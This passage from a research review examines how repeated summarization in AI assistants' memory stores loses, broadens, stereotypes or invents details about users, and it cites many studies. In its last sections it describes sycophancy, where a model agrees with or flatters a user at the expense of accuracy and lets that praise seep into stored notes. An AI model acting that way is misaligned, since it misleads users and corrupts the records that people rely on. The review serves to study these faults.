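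Developers can also limit when consolidation happens, which researchers call gating. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that had to turn every new batch of puzzles into lessons with agents that could choose to keep the raw records. The agents with a choice mostly kept the raw records and were about twice as accurate as the others. Agents that could keep or delete raw records but never write lessons did equally well. When the researchers removed the raw records and left only the lessons, accuracy fell to the same level as with no memory. For a user's notes, a comparable gate would leave the knitting entry unchanged until the user said something new about knitting.

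The effect of compaction also depends on task length. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, compaction helped some agents on long tasks, where they would otherwise have lost track. On short tasks, agents that tended to stop too early scored 8 points lower with it. Compaction also raised the cost by 20% to 80%, because every step needed an extra call to rewrite the memory. A system that rewrites its notes when there is little to compress may therefore cost more to run and end up with worse notes.

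A gate could instead check each new memory against the conversations before storing it, but current checks accept many unsupported memories. Liu and Zhao had three models judge 391 real memory entries, 78 of which went beyond the evidence. Depending on the model and the method, the checks accepted 59% to 90% of those 78. Asking for more thorough checking could also make a model reject valid memories. When Gemma had to confirm four additional details, all of them true, the share of valid memories it accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

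## Does the record slide toward the model's defaults?

A *default* is whatever the model prior makes most likely, so it is what a model does or assumes when it has no record of the user. Suppose an assistant without notes usually writes lists of about ten bullet points, and the engineer has asked for no more than seven. If compaction drops that request, the request is lost but not distorted. The assistant falls back on its default when it replies, so the lists grow back to ten, and the engineer may well conclude that the assistant's habits have overridden the instruction. If a rewrite instead changes the note to "no more than ten bullet points", that is a distortion. The engineer gets ten bullet points either way, so the only way to tell which happened is to check the stored text.

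Another user might have asked for lists of about ten items, which is roughly what the model writes by default. If compaction dropped that request, the lists would stay the same and the user wouldn't notice. Random forgetting can therefore look like a drift toward the defaults, because users notice it only when they wanted something different.

### Twenty unusual constraints

*Facts as First Class Objects*, by Zahn, Chana and colleagues, claims that compaction makes the record drift toward the model's defaults. They scattered 20 project constraints that departed from common practice through a simulated 88-turn conversation, stating each one once. For example, the software had to retry a failed request up to seven times instead of the usual three, and the team couldn't use Redis, a popular data store, because the client had vetoed it. A model then compacted the conversation three times in a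 chain, with more work between compactions. They ran the experiment five times and averaged the results.

| Compactions | Total compression | Constraints kept | Partly kept | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 1% | 53% |

With the full conversation, the model got all 20 right. After the compactions, it continued confidently and broke constraints that had disappeared from its summary. Zahn and colleagues conclude that "drift is specifically toward the reasonable default, not random noise".

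The table is good evidence of loss, but it can't show that the record slides toward the model's defaults. Zahn and colleagues chose every constraint to differ from the default, so losing any of them could only move the model's behavior toward the default. A model that forgot constraints at random would also go back to three retries whenever it forgot the seven. One of the lost items was the project's contact person, which has no obvious default.

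In a separate test, Zahn and colleagues had Claude compress 2,000 invented drug facts about 37-fold in one pass, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 8 correctly, said it no longer had the information for the other 12, and gave no wrong answers. The compression appears to have lost facts without distorting them, but the facts were arbitrary measurements for compounds with names like DRG-0042, so the model had no default to fall back on. It might behave differently with a retry limit, where three is an obvious guess. Zero wrong answers out of 12 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 22%. The 40% recall is doubtful too, since a later comparison in the same paper gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 0% after only fivefold compression.

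### What a fair test would compare

To distinguish a pull toward the model's defaults from plain forgetting, researchers could pair each unusual constraint with an ordinary one. Half of the conversations would include "Retry limit is 7" and the other half "Retry limit is 3", with the same wording apart from the number and in the same place. Researchers would read the stored text after three compactions. The table shows four possible results, with invented figures.

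| Explanation | "Limit is 7" survives | "Limit is 3" survives | Wrong numbers in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forgetting | 46% | 46% | None |
| Selective omission of unusual facts | 46% | 75% | None |
| Selective omission of obvious facts | 46% | 20% | None |
| Distortion toward the default | 46% | 75% | 7 often becomes 3, but 3 rarely becomes 7 |

All four results agree with the 46% that Zahn and colleagues found. The third is a sensible way to save space, because a model that has lost "Limit is 3" will probably use three retries anyway. It would make the user look more unusual in the store than they are, which is the opposite of a slide toward the default.

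The comparison has to use the stored text, because a model scored only on its behavior would get nearly every ordinary constraint right no matter how many were missing from that text. The researchers could also include constraints on both sides of the default of 3, such as limits of 1 and 7. Under the convergence formula, altered values should then move toward 3 from both directions.

Compaction may also favor some instructions over others for reasons unrelated to defaults. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept about 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge model. They dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as specifications of what to build. An agent can often recover a specification from the code it has already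 written, but not a rule about its own behavior, such as "Never give me more than seven bullet points." A fair test would therefore also have to match constraints by type, since "never use Redis" might disappear sooner than "use PostgreSQL" even if neither was a default.

### Texts that chains move toward

Another approach is to start chains from many texts and see whether they end up alike. An *attractor* is a kind of text that chains move toward from many starting points. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) looked for attractors using 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Each chain repeated one instruction for 50 steps, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. They ran five chains per text for each instruction and each of six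 models, and measured each text's toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

They estimated the attractor by fitting a straight line to the 100 chains for each model and instruction:

final value = I + s × initial value

The attractor's position is the value that the line leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s), and its strength is 1 − |s|. If I is 400 characters and s is 0.2, the attractor is at 400/0.8 = 500 characters and has a strength of 0.8. A text of 200 characters then ends at 440, and one of 2,000 ends at 800. This is the earlier convergence formula with all 50 steps treated as one, so a pull of only 1% per step would produce a strength of about 0.4.

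Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every property, model and instruction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any line with a slope between −1 and 1 has one. Two Llama models also produced two separate clusters of positivity scores, which a single attractor can't describe. But a forecast based on the first 10 steps roughly matched the texts after 50 steps when compared by eye, so the method has some predictive value.

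The strength of the attraction depended heavily on the instruction, with "continue" producing the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. One starting text was a furious message from a Vietnam veteran who called someone an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was a calm note that discussed ending a friendship and complained of "a lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". After 50 rounds of continuing, the same message had become a tribute to a dead friend.

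Those instructions also differ in ways other than how much freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction was again stronger when the model had more freedom, except for length. A memory prompt that asks for a helpful portrait of the user may therefore move the record closer to the model's defaults than one that asks the model to update a list of facts.

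Attraction was weaker for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B than for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer. When two models took turns, the attractor was often, but not always, somewhere between the attractors each model had on its own.

These chains are evidence that repeated rewriting can make texts more alike, at least in tone and style. They don't show that the texts converge on the model's default, because Perez and colleagues didn't measure what each model writes without a starting text. They also didn't check individual facts. A stored memory could become calmer and shorter but still give the right limit on bullet points.

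### How much the prompt decides

If instructions have such a strong effect, some apparent tendencies of models may come from the researchers' prompts. *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024) passed messages along a chain of 15 model-based agents. It found that the agents were relatively accurate compared with people and tended to expand a message, whereas people shorten it. But their prompt included the instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible".

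*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations that use language models, reran this experiment with GPT-3.5. It used the same 20 messages and ran 100 chains in each of three conditions: with the accuracy instruction, without it, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. Without the accuracy instruction, the messages moved away from their original meaning significantly faster. Similarity fell by about an extra 0.011 per step, or roughly 0.16 over the whole chain, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

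The paper also reports no significant difference between giving no instruction and asking for inaccuracy (p = 0.079), but this doesn't show that the two conditions were equivalent. The estimated difference was about four times as large as the one for removing the accuracy instruction, though much less certain.

*The PIMMUR Principles* criticizes chains like those of Perez and colleagues because the agents merely paraphrase a text, whereas people absorb it into what they already believe. The objection is fair when the chains are used to model human society, but it matters less here because a memory system does rewrite text.

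The rerun implies that the rate of decay in a memory system depends on the prompt as well as the model. A study that tells the model to preserve everything could underestimate the losses in a product with a looser prompt, and the reverse is also possible. The direction of change could also depend on the prompt, but this experiment measured only similarity, which doesn't show direction.

The prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, instructs the model to include "important context, constraints, or user preferences" but also to be concise, according to *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*. Such instructions don't guarantee that summaries will keep this information. In the benchmark runs of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, summaries omitted the task's rules even though the prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

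### Paraphrases that go round in circles

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found loops like those that Geng and colleagues found in repeated rephrasing. When models paraphrased texts for 15 rounds, each new version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In their example, the original sentence describes the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a way to stop 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". In GPT-4o mini's paraphrases, this was "dominating the minority" in round seven, "overpowering the minority" in round eight, and "dominating" again in round nine.

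They scored this pattern from 0 to 1, where 1 means every version is identical to the one two rounds before. On English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81, GPT-4o mini 0.83 and Llama 3 70B 0.60. A normal paraphrase, which the researchers put at a distance of 0.68 from its source, would score only 0.32. Similar cycles appeared when models polished a text, clarified it, made it more formal, or translated it back and forth.

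The cycles continued even when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

This result comes closest so far to showing a pull toward a default, because later versions also became more predictable. Successive paraphrases by other models became easier for Llama 3 8B to predict, which suggests that different models tend toward some of the same wording. However, the experiment's design encouraged this, because at each round the software generated ten candidates and passed on the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. When the researchers picked a candidate at random instead, the cycles became weaker.

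Models with stronger cycles also tended to preserve the meaning better. A memory store could still lose wording that carries information about the user. Replacing "steamrolling" with "dominating" would lose some of the anger, and replacing "Mostly I knit" with "enjoys knitting" would lose some of what the user implied.

### Claims that grow broader

The clearest evidence that summaries shift in a consistent direction comes from medical research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. It counted as restricted if it was limited to the people in the study, used the past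 tense, and gave no advice.

Unlike Zahn and colleagues, they counted changes in both directions. Of the 100 medical abstracts they gave to the newer models, 80 had only restricted conclusions and 20 had a broad one, so the models had four times as many chances to broaden a conclusion as to narrow one. The percentages in the table account for this. They used a simple request for a summary, with no instruction about accuracy.

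| Model | Restricted conclusions made broad | Broad conclusions made restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

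Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o tended strongly to broaden conclusions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no such tendency, even though its raw counts were 14 and 3. The right-hand column is imprecise because it is based on only 20 broad abstracts, so we can't tell from the table whether ChatGPT-4.5 tended to broaden or narrow conclusions.

These were single summaries, but we can estimate the effect of repeated summarization if the rates stayed the same. With ChatGPT-4o, the share of texts with a broad conclusion would rise from 20% to 65% after one pass and 76% after two, then settle at 80%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share would still rise to about 54%, even though the model is about as likely to narrow a broad conclusion as to broaden a restricted one. If most of the original conclusions are restricted, equal rates still make the collection broader because there are more conclusions to broaden than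 to narrow.

A prompt that told models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Most models got worse, including DeepSeek, which went from 29 broadened abstracts to 67, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 14 to 8. An accuracy instruction helped in the telephone-game rerun, but that experiment measured overall similarity, which barely changes when "reduced" becomes "reduces". Lowering the temperature, which makes the model's word choice less random, reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

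Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be responsible, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, widely applicable statements. If so, broad claims reflect a default writing style rather than a belief about the subject. The same habit could affect notes about a user. A single request for a short answer could become "prefers short answers", and "I've failed that course twice now" could become "struggles with courses". But medical abstracts are very different from personal conversations, so the percentages don't apply to notes about users.

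Published writing shows a similar change. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into wide use, while assertive language stayed about the same. This fits the idea that models remove hedges without making the text more assertive. But the study compares two periods, and researchers may also have changed how they write for other reasons.

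Newer models still overstate existing research. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models 40 questions drawn from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The gap between these two rates ranged from 30 to 90 percentage points across the six leading models. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately but also to have larger gaps. The error went mainly in one direction. When the supplied papers did answer a question, the leading models correctly said so in 88% to 100% of ordinary answers.

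The models also recognized most of their overstatements when Zyskind had them check each cited paper separately. Building the answer from the model's own judgment and those checks raised Astra's plain reporting from 8% to 95%. A memory system could check each note against the user's words in a separate step, instead of adding a request for accuracy to the note-writing prompt. This may work less well for memories, since the checks Liu and Zhao tested on real memory entries missed most of the unsupported ones.

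## Does the record slide toward stereotype?

Some of a model's defaults are assumptions about groups of people. *Stereotyping a record* means letting expectations about a group replace evidence about the individual, or outlast it. The invented engineer's "Mostly I knit" is a convenient test case because few people would expect a retired army engineer to say it.

A record can become stereotyped in two ways. In *selective omission*, details that don't fit the stereotype, such as the knitting, disappear more often than details that do. In *over-inference*, the model adds a claim that the user's statements don't support, such as "disciplined" or "enjoys military history". Calling the engineer "he" is also over-inference, because the engineer never mentioned gender.

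The engineer also belongs to more than one group, so researchers have to name the group before they start counting. A store that dropped the army career and kept the knitting, for example, might fit the stereotype of a grandmother. Over-inference also includes unsupported details that aren't typical of any group, such as "has a blue front door."

The convergence argument predicts stereotyping only if the model's prior contains the stereotype. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) looked for gender patterns in children's stories that 15 models wrote about daughters and sons. GPT-4.1 used words about warmth and relationships more often for daughters in all five sets of stories, by roughly 4% to 9% after normalization. For words about ambition and independence, the difference was smaller and changed direction between sets. This suggests that a model's prior can contain one part of a familiar stereotype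 without the other.

### Which details survive a summary

*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) is the most direct test of selective omission in a chain, though it used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is now very old. ChatGPT was given the story that Kashima had used in human chains, in which a husband hoping for a promotion invites his boss to a dinner party. His wife cooks for the party, which fits gender stereotypes, and goes out for drinks with friends beforehand, which doesn't. The prompt asked ChatGPT to shorten the story and allowed it to omit information. ChatGPT then summarized its own output twice, for three passes in total. The experiment ran five such chains.

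This was one of five experiments, each based on an earlier study with people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield registered their predictions in advance, and ChatGPT showed the predicted bias in all five.

| Details that survived better | Compared with | Average difference in share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Fit gender stereotypes | Contradict them | 5.8 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange | Other kinds | 7.6 points |
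| Negative events | Positive events | 11.7 points |
| Social information | Nonsocial information | 32.1 points |
| Threats | Other negative or neutral statements | 52.3 points |

The stereotype effect, at 5.8 points, was the smallest of the five. In a record with 20 facts that fit a stereotype and 20 that contradict it, that would amount to about one fact.

Most of the change happened in ChatGPT's first summary, and later summaries stayed broadly the same. From the first summary, ChatGPT also favored details that fit the stereotype, whereas people early in Kashima's chains had favored details that contradicted it. The bias seems to have entered in the first summary and carried over into later ones, rather than building up gradually. However, the statistical analysis averaged over the three summaries, so it didn't test whether this preference grew. Three rounds are also few compared with the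 hundreds a memory store may go through.

All five chains also started from the same story, so the result is good evidence that this version of ChatGPT would treat that story the same way again, but weaker evidence about other stories. The two sets of details may have differed in other ways, such as how much they mattered to the plot.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the stereotype test on a current model. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) used much longer chains of 100 rewrites and had people read texts from before and after. Readers found the rewritten texts more polished and credible, even though the facts had deteriorated and the range of perspectives had narrowed. Fewer perspectives don't necessarily mean more stereotypes, but the readers' judgments are a reason not to trust a profile just because it reads well.

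Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured only which original details remained. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* points out that this method leaves out invented details, so the experiment did not measure over-inference.

### Summaries of real lives

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to a user's record. In 154 interviews, Americans described their lives as chapters of a book, using about 3,500 words on average. Three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters summarized the interviews, focusing on how each person found meaning in life. Three psychology researchers then read eight of the interviews in full and checked the summaries for stereotypes.

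Summaries seem to have stereotyped people both by leaving out details and by adding claims. One man had done well academically before family problems contributed to an addiction, but a summary left out his early success and described his entire life as revolving around addiction. A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people, and a summary turned this into a "hatred for white people".

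The researchers found racial stereotypes in 8% to 21% of the summaries of Black interviewees, depending on the model, and in none of the summaries of white interviewees. They found gender stereotypes more often in summaries about men (25% to 33%) than in those about women (8% to 12%). With only eight interviews, one unusual life story could shift these figures a lot. The raters also agreed only moderately. They rated no human-written summaries, so we can't tell whether a person would have stereotyped less.

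In a second test, Subbiah and colleagues had each model summarize every interview again, this time with a sentence stating the person's race and gender, and compared the core values the model listed with and without that sentence. With it, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth for Black men. One of the Llama models listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women. The interviews themselves were unchanged, so the added label must have caused these shifts. They were often small, but many memory stores keep this kind of label, and a model that consolidates the store would be given it at every pass.

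### The same care notes with the gender changed

Changing only the group label isolates its effect more cleanly. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with real notes that London social workers had written about older people's care needs. Rickman excluded notes that wouldn't make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and used Llama 3 to make a gender-swapped copy of each remaining note. This produced 617 pairs in which "Mrs Smith" and "Mr Smith" had the same illnesses, flat and difficulty walking.

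The standard behind the test is *counterfactual fairness*. If x is everything in the notes except gender, a and a′ are the two genders, and R is the summarizing model, the summaries are fair when

P(R(x, a) = s) = P(R(x, a′) = s)

for every possible summary s. Two summaries can differ by chance even when a model meets this condition, so Rickman compared word counts across thousands of summaries from four models, at six length limits. The table gives the counts for the two newer models, both from 2024.

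| Words about | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Google's Gemma mentioned all three subjects 5% to 10% more often for men, and each difference was statistically significant. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, so the bias isn't inevitable when a language model summarizes notes about people. But Llama 3 may be biased on other texts, since Rickman cites work that found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia material.

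In one pair, Gemma's summary for the man reported that he went to hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". The woman's summary described these conditions as "subsequent health complications". Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men, and more often described women as managing "despite" their difficulties.

Gemma also used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the person. Under a tight length limit, the extra words in a woman's summary could displace facts that a man's summary would keep.

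Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses. A search for 54 medical terms across all four models' summaries found only 18 cases where a summary included a diagnosis that was not in the notes, out of about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma's differences came mainly from leaving out women's conditions, not from making up conditions for men. But the search covered only diagnoses, so it wouldn't have found an invented personality trait.

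The test shows that gender changed how Gemma summarized identical evidence, but it is less clear which stereotype caused the change. The test can't show what Gemma associated with women, and poor health is not an obvious stereotype of older men. It also used only single summaries of short notes. A matched test for the engineer would replace "retired army engineer" with "retired primary school teacher", leave every other remark unchanged, and compare how often the summaries still mentioned knitting.

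### Claims that nobody supplied

The largest study of over-inference is *The Personalization Mirage*, in which Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) introduced a test called MirageBench. They wrote or collected profiles of 150 imaginary users, each with 15 attributes, and gave twelve models only three remarks by each user. The models then carried out six personalized tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the user's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the 143,616 claims they made about users into four categories.

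| Category | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "Enjoys rock climbing", from a user who called a climbing trip amazing | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | "Might be a night owl", from a user still watching anime at 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Has a "modern and functional" apartment, from a software engineer | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Wants a partner who shares a "passion for adventure", from a climber with a cat | 31.1% |

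The over-inference rate is the share of claims that are stereotyped or fabricated. It averaged 41.6% and ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small model. A human annotator who sorted 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was an over-inference.

Only a quarter of the over-inferences were stereotypes. The rest, such as the warm lighting and few plants in the software engineer's apartment, had no basis in the evidence. A model that gave nearly everyone houseplants would still be following a default, but one about homes rather than engineers. An audit that looked only for stereotypes would miss most of the over-inferences.

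The 41.6% doesn't estimate how much of a memory store is false, because the prompt told the models to "be specific and personalized" and some tasks almost require invention. Over-inference reached 57.8% when users asked the models to describe their home, compared with 27.0% for the birthday present. Letters of recommendation had one of the lowest rates of stereotypes (7.8%) but the highest rate of fabrication (40.4%), because such letters normally praise specific achievements. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and explain why, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. Extraction is usually more like making that list than writing a dating profile. About 9% of the entries in the donated ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined were weakly supported or unsupported.

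Comparing the types of user is more informative for the engineer. A third of the imaginary users fit common expectations, such as a female nurse who does yoga. Another third went against them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds. The rest were neutral.

| Type of user | Stereotyped claims | Fabricated claims | Total over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits expectations | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
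| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Defies expectations | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

All 12 models over-inferred less about users who defied expectations than about those who fitted them. The models saw only the three remarks, so the difference must have come from those remarks. The models over-inferred about as much for users who fitted expectations as for neutral ones, which suggests that contrary details reduce stereotyping more than typical details increase it.

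If so, selective omission could lead to more over-inference. While the store includes the knitting, it contains evidence that the engineer isn't a typical old soldier. If one pass drops the knitting, the next starts from a record much like those of users who fit the stereotype, and may add stereotypical claims. This is plausible, but Sun and colleagues didn't test it. They compared different users, who may have differed in other ways, rather than running the task on the same user's record with and without a contrary detail.

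### Guesses that stay in the store

Sun and colleagues also ran a pilot, with only two imaginary users, in which each model updated a structured memory over eight rounds of conversation. The memory had fields for preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions, and the prompt allowed the model to remove an earlier entry only if a new message directly contradicted it. Both the fields and this rule make the memory more likely to grow.

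The average number of inferred attributes rose from 18.5 after the first round to 125 after the eighth for GPT-5.5, and from 15.5 to 104.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 nano went only from 14.5 to 15, because it replaced about 82% of its entries each round, whereas GPT-5.5 removed only 0.4%. All the models had the same prompt, so the difference between them is better evidence than the growth itself.

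The researchers never saw a model withdraw a guess because a later message contradicted it, even though the prompt allowed this. For example, in the second round, GPT-5.5 stored a guess that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". In the seventh, the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun", but the model kept the entry.

Sun and colleagues counted all inferred attributes in their pilot, some of which will have been reasonable. They don't report how many were stereotypes, so we can't conclude that the stores became more stereotyped over time. A fair follow-up would use many more users, let the model delete entries freely, and separate stereotypes from other entries at every round.

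The field for personality traits may have encouraged guesses, much as the fixed number of traits did in the human chains that Dallimore and colleagues ran. Some memory designs explicitly ask for more detail. *Bi-Mem* (2026) describes a system whose prompt tells the model to write a detailed paragraph of five to ten sentences about each aspect of a user, including personality, and not to be brief. A second prompt has the model compare individual memories with this portrait. If a memory omits a connection to the portrait that is "likely present in the scene", the model adds a sentence pointing it out. If the portrait describes the engineer as a disciplined military man, for example, the note about failing a course twice might gain a sentence about soldierly persistence, which a later reader could take as evidence for the portrait. The original note would survive beside the addition, because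 the prompt forbids changes to the existing text.

### When a conversation becomes a profile

A memory store could also lead to stereotyped replies even if every entry is true. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had seven models answer 55 questions about values on behalf of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. In one condition, a model received a short profile with details such as age, education and occupation. In another, it received a conversation about careers or investments that mentioned those details in passing. In a third, it received nothing about the person.

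Zhong and colleagues counted a person as homogenized if the model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. If m is the model's set of answers, h the person's and c the group's median answers, the condition is

‖m − c‖ < ‖h − c‖,

where the bars mean distance. Substituting the answers of another real member of the group would meet this condition about half the time, so a rate well above 50% suggests that the model is answering for the group. The rate averaged 66.2% with profiles and 43.8% with conversations.

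| Model | Homogenized: profile | Homogenized: conversation | Match with the person: nothing | Match: profile | Match: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.2% | 71.7% | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.8% | 32.4% | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 40.0% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The last three columns give the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's own, with the two conversation topics averaged. With a conversation, GPT-5.1's answers were much further from the group's typical answers, but they matched the individual's slightly less well than when the model had no information about them. Random errors would also lower the homogenization rate, so a lower rate doesn't show that the answers got closer to the person's own.

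Part of the explanation is that GPT-5 played the user in these conversations, working from the same demographic details, so they contained no real evidence about what that person valued. Zhong and colleagues also tested four models on 80 real conversations between people and chatbots. Three moved further from the group average than they had with a profile, which makes it less likely that the effect comes only from artificial dialogue. This check did not measure how well the models agreed with the person.

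Homogenization also fell as conversations got longer, but how much and how quickly depended on the model. GPT-5.1 homogenized 85% of people after one turn of a career conversation, 81% after three and 24% after all five. DeepSeek-V3 improved more gradually, and Qwen2.5-72B barely improved.

Compaction turns a long conversation into something more like a profile, so these results suggest that it could make replies more stereotyped without adding any false statements. A related study, *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026), also found that static profiles made simulated people within a group too alike and exaggerated the differences between groups. But neither study tested compaction. Zhong and colleagues didn't summarize a conversation and ask the same questions again, and their two conditions also used differently worded prompts.

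Adding personal details to a profile may not be enough to prevent this. In a small follow-up with GPT-5.1, Zhong and colleagues took statements about a person's values, such as "strongly values family", from the person's own survey answers and presented them as if they came from the assistant's memory. Homogenization rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. Others in the person's group often share such values, so the statements may have reinforced the stereotype. "Mostly I knit" might work better than "values discipline", because it distinguishes the engineer from other retired soldiers.

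### Prejudice that came from the user

A memory system can also pass on prejudice it did not create. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 exchanges between a user and an assistant, with six models and three memory systems. The user asked ordinary exam questions, but another model rewrote up to 30% of them to include prejudice. In some, the user blamed a personal setback on the supposed failings of a particular group.

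Every 20 exchanges, the researchers asked the assistant to score imaginary people who differed only in a characteristic such as race, age or religion. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, so two groups averaging 60 and 70 out of 100 would give a bias of 5. After 80 exchanges in which 30% of the questions contained prejudice, bias had risen by 5.65 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the memory product mem0. The increase was much smaller for some other combinations, such as 0.23 for Claude 3 Haiku with a system called Letta.

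When Ma and colleagues inserted prejudice of only one type, other types of bias also increased in about 70% of the comparisons. But prejudice about age often reduced other types of bias, perhaps because the remarks about age focused the assistant on speed and efficiency.

This is evidence that memory can carry bias from one conversation into later decisions, but not that summarization produces the bias. The prejudice was already in the raw record, and in the study's formal description, the software simply adds each exchange to the memory. The scores were also about other people, not the user whose memories the system held.

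Rewriting could still make matters worse by leaving out who said something. If the engineer once complained that young recruits are lazy, a note attributing the remark to the engineer would record it accurately, but a note that reads only "Young recruits are lazy" would present the opinion as fact. Ma and colleagues measured the assistant's decisions rather than the wording of its notes, so their results can't show how often that happens.

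## Does the record slide toward a flattering picture?

An assistant's notes might flatter a user by making the user look better than the conversations do. People often use "flattery" for two other problems as well. The notes might keep the user's beliefs but leave out the objections to them, or the assistant might agree with the user more often because it has notes. Only the first two of these three problems can be distortions of the memory store, because an assistant can agree too readily even when every note is accurate.

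The invented engineer said "I've failed that course twice now." A flattering note might read "is working hard to complete a demanding course," which omits the failures and adds the hard work. Leaving out an objection is a separate fault from flattery, as the request for antibiotics shows. "Believes antibiotics cure colds" omits the assistant's correction but makes the engineer look worse, while "understands that antibiotics don't work on viruses" is flattering but equally unsupported.

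Researchers call the third problem *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026) defines a memory-related version, in which a question calls for a neutral, factual answer but stored information about the user's beliefs or traits biases the answer toward the user's side. This can happen even when the memory is accurate. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) similarly treats the problem as relying too much on old information about the user.

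Sycophancy can still make the record flattering later. Suppose the assistant reads an accurate note about the course and tells the engineer that carrying on after failing twice shows real determination. That remark will be in the transcript the next time the model updates the notes. Unless the model keeps track of who said what, it may record the engineer as "determined".

### Do summaries soften failures?

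Notes could plausibly flatter users because companies train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like approval. A model trained this way may be polite in its notes as well as its replies. But a summary can also make a failure sound worse. For example, "struggles academically" is harsher than anything the engineer said. Researchers have to count changes in both directions to find out whether summaries lean one way.

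Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues made such a count for single summaries in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025). Four models, all small or now outdated, summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews. GPT-4o mini classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The tone changed in 21.86% of cases. The table shows the total changes in each direction, averaged over the four models.

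| Source | Summary more positive | Summary more negative |
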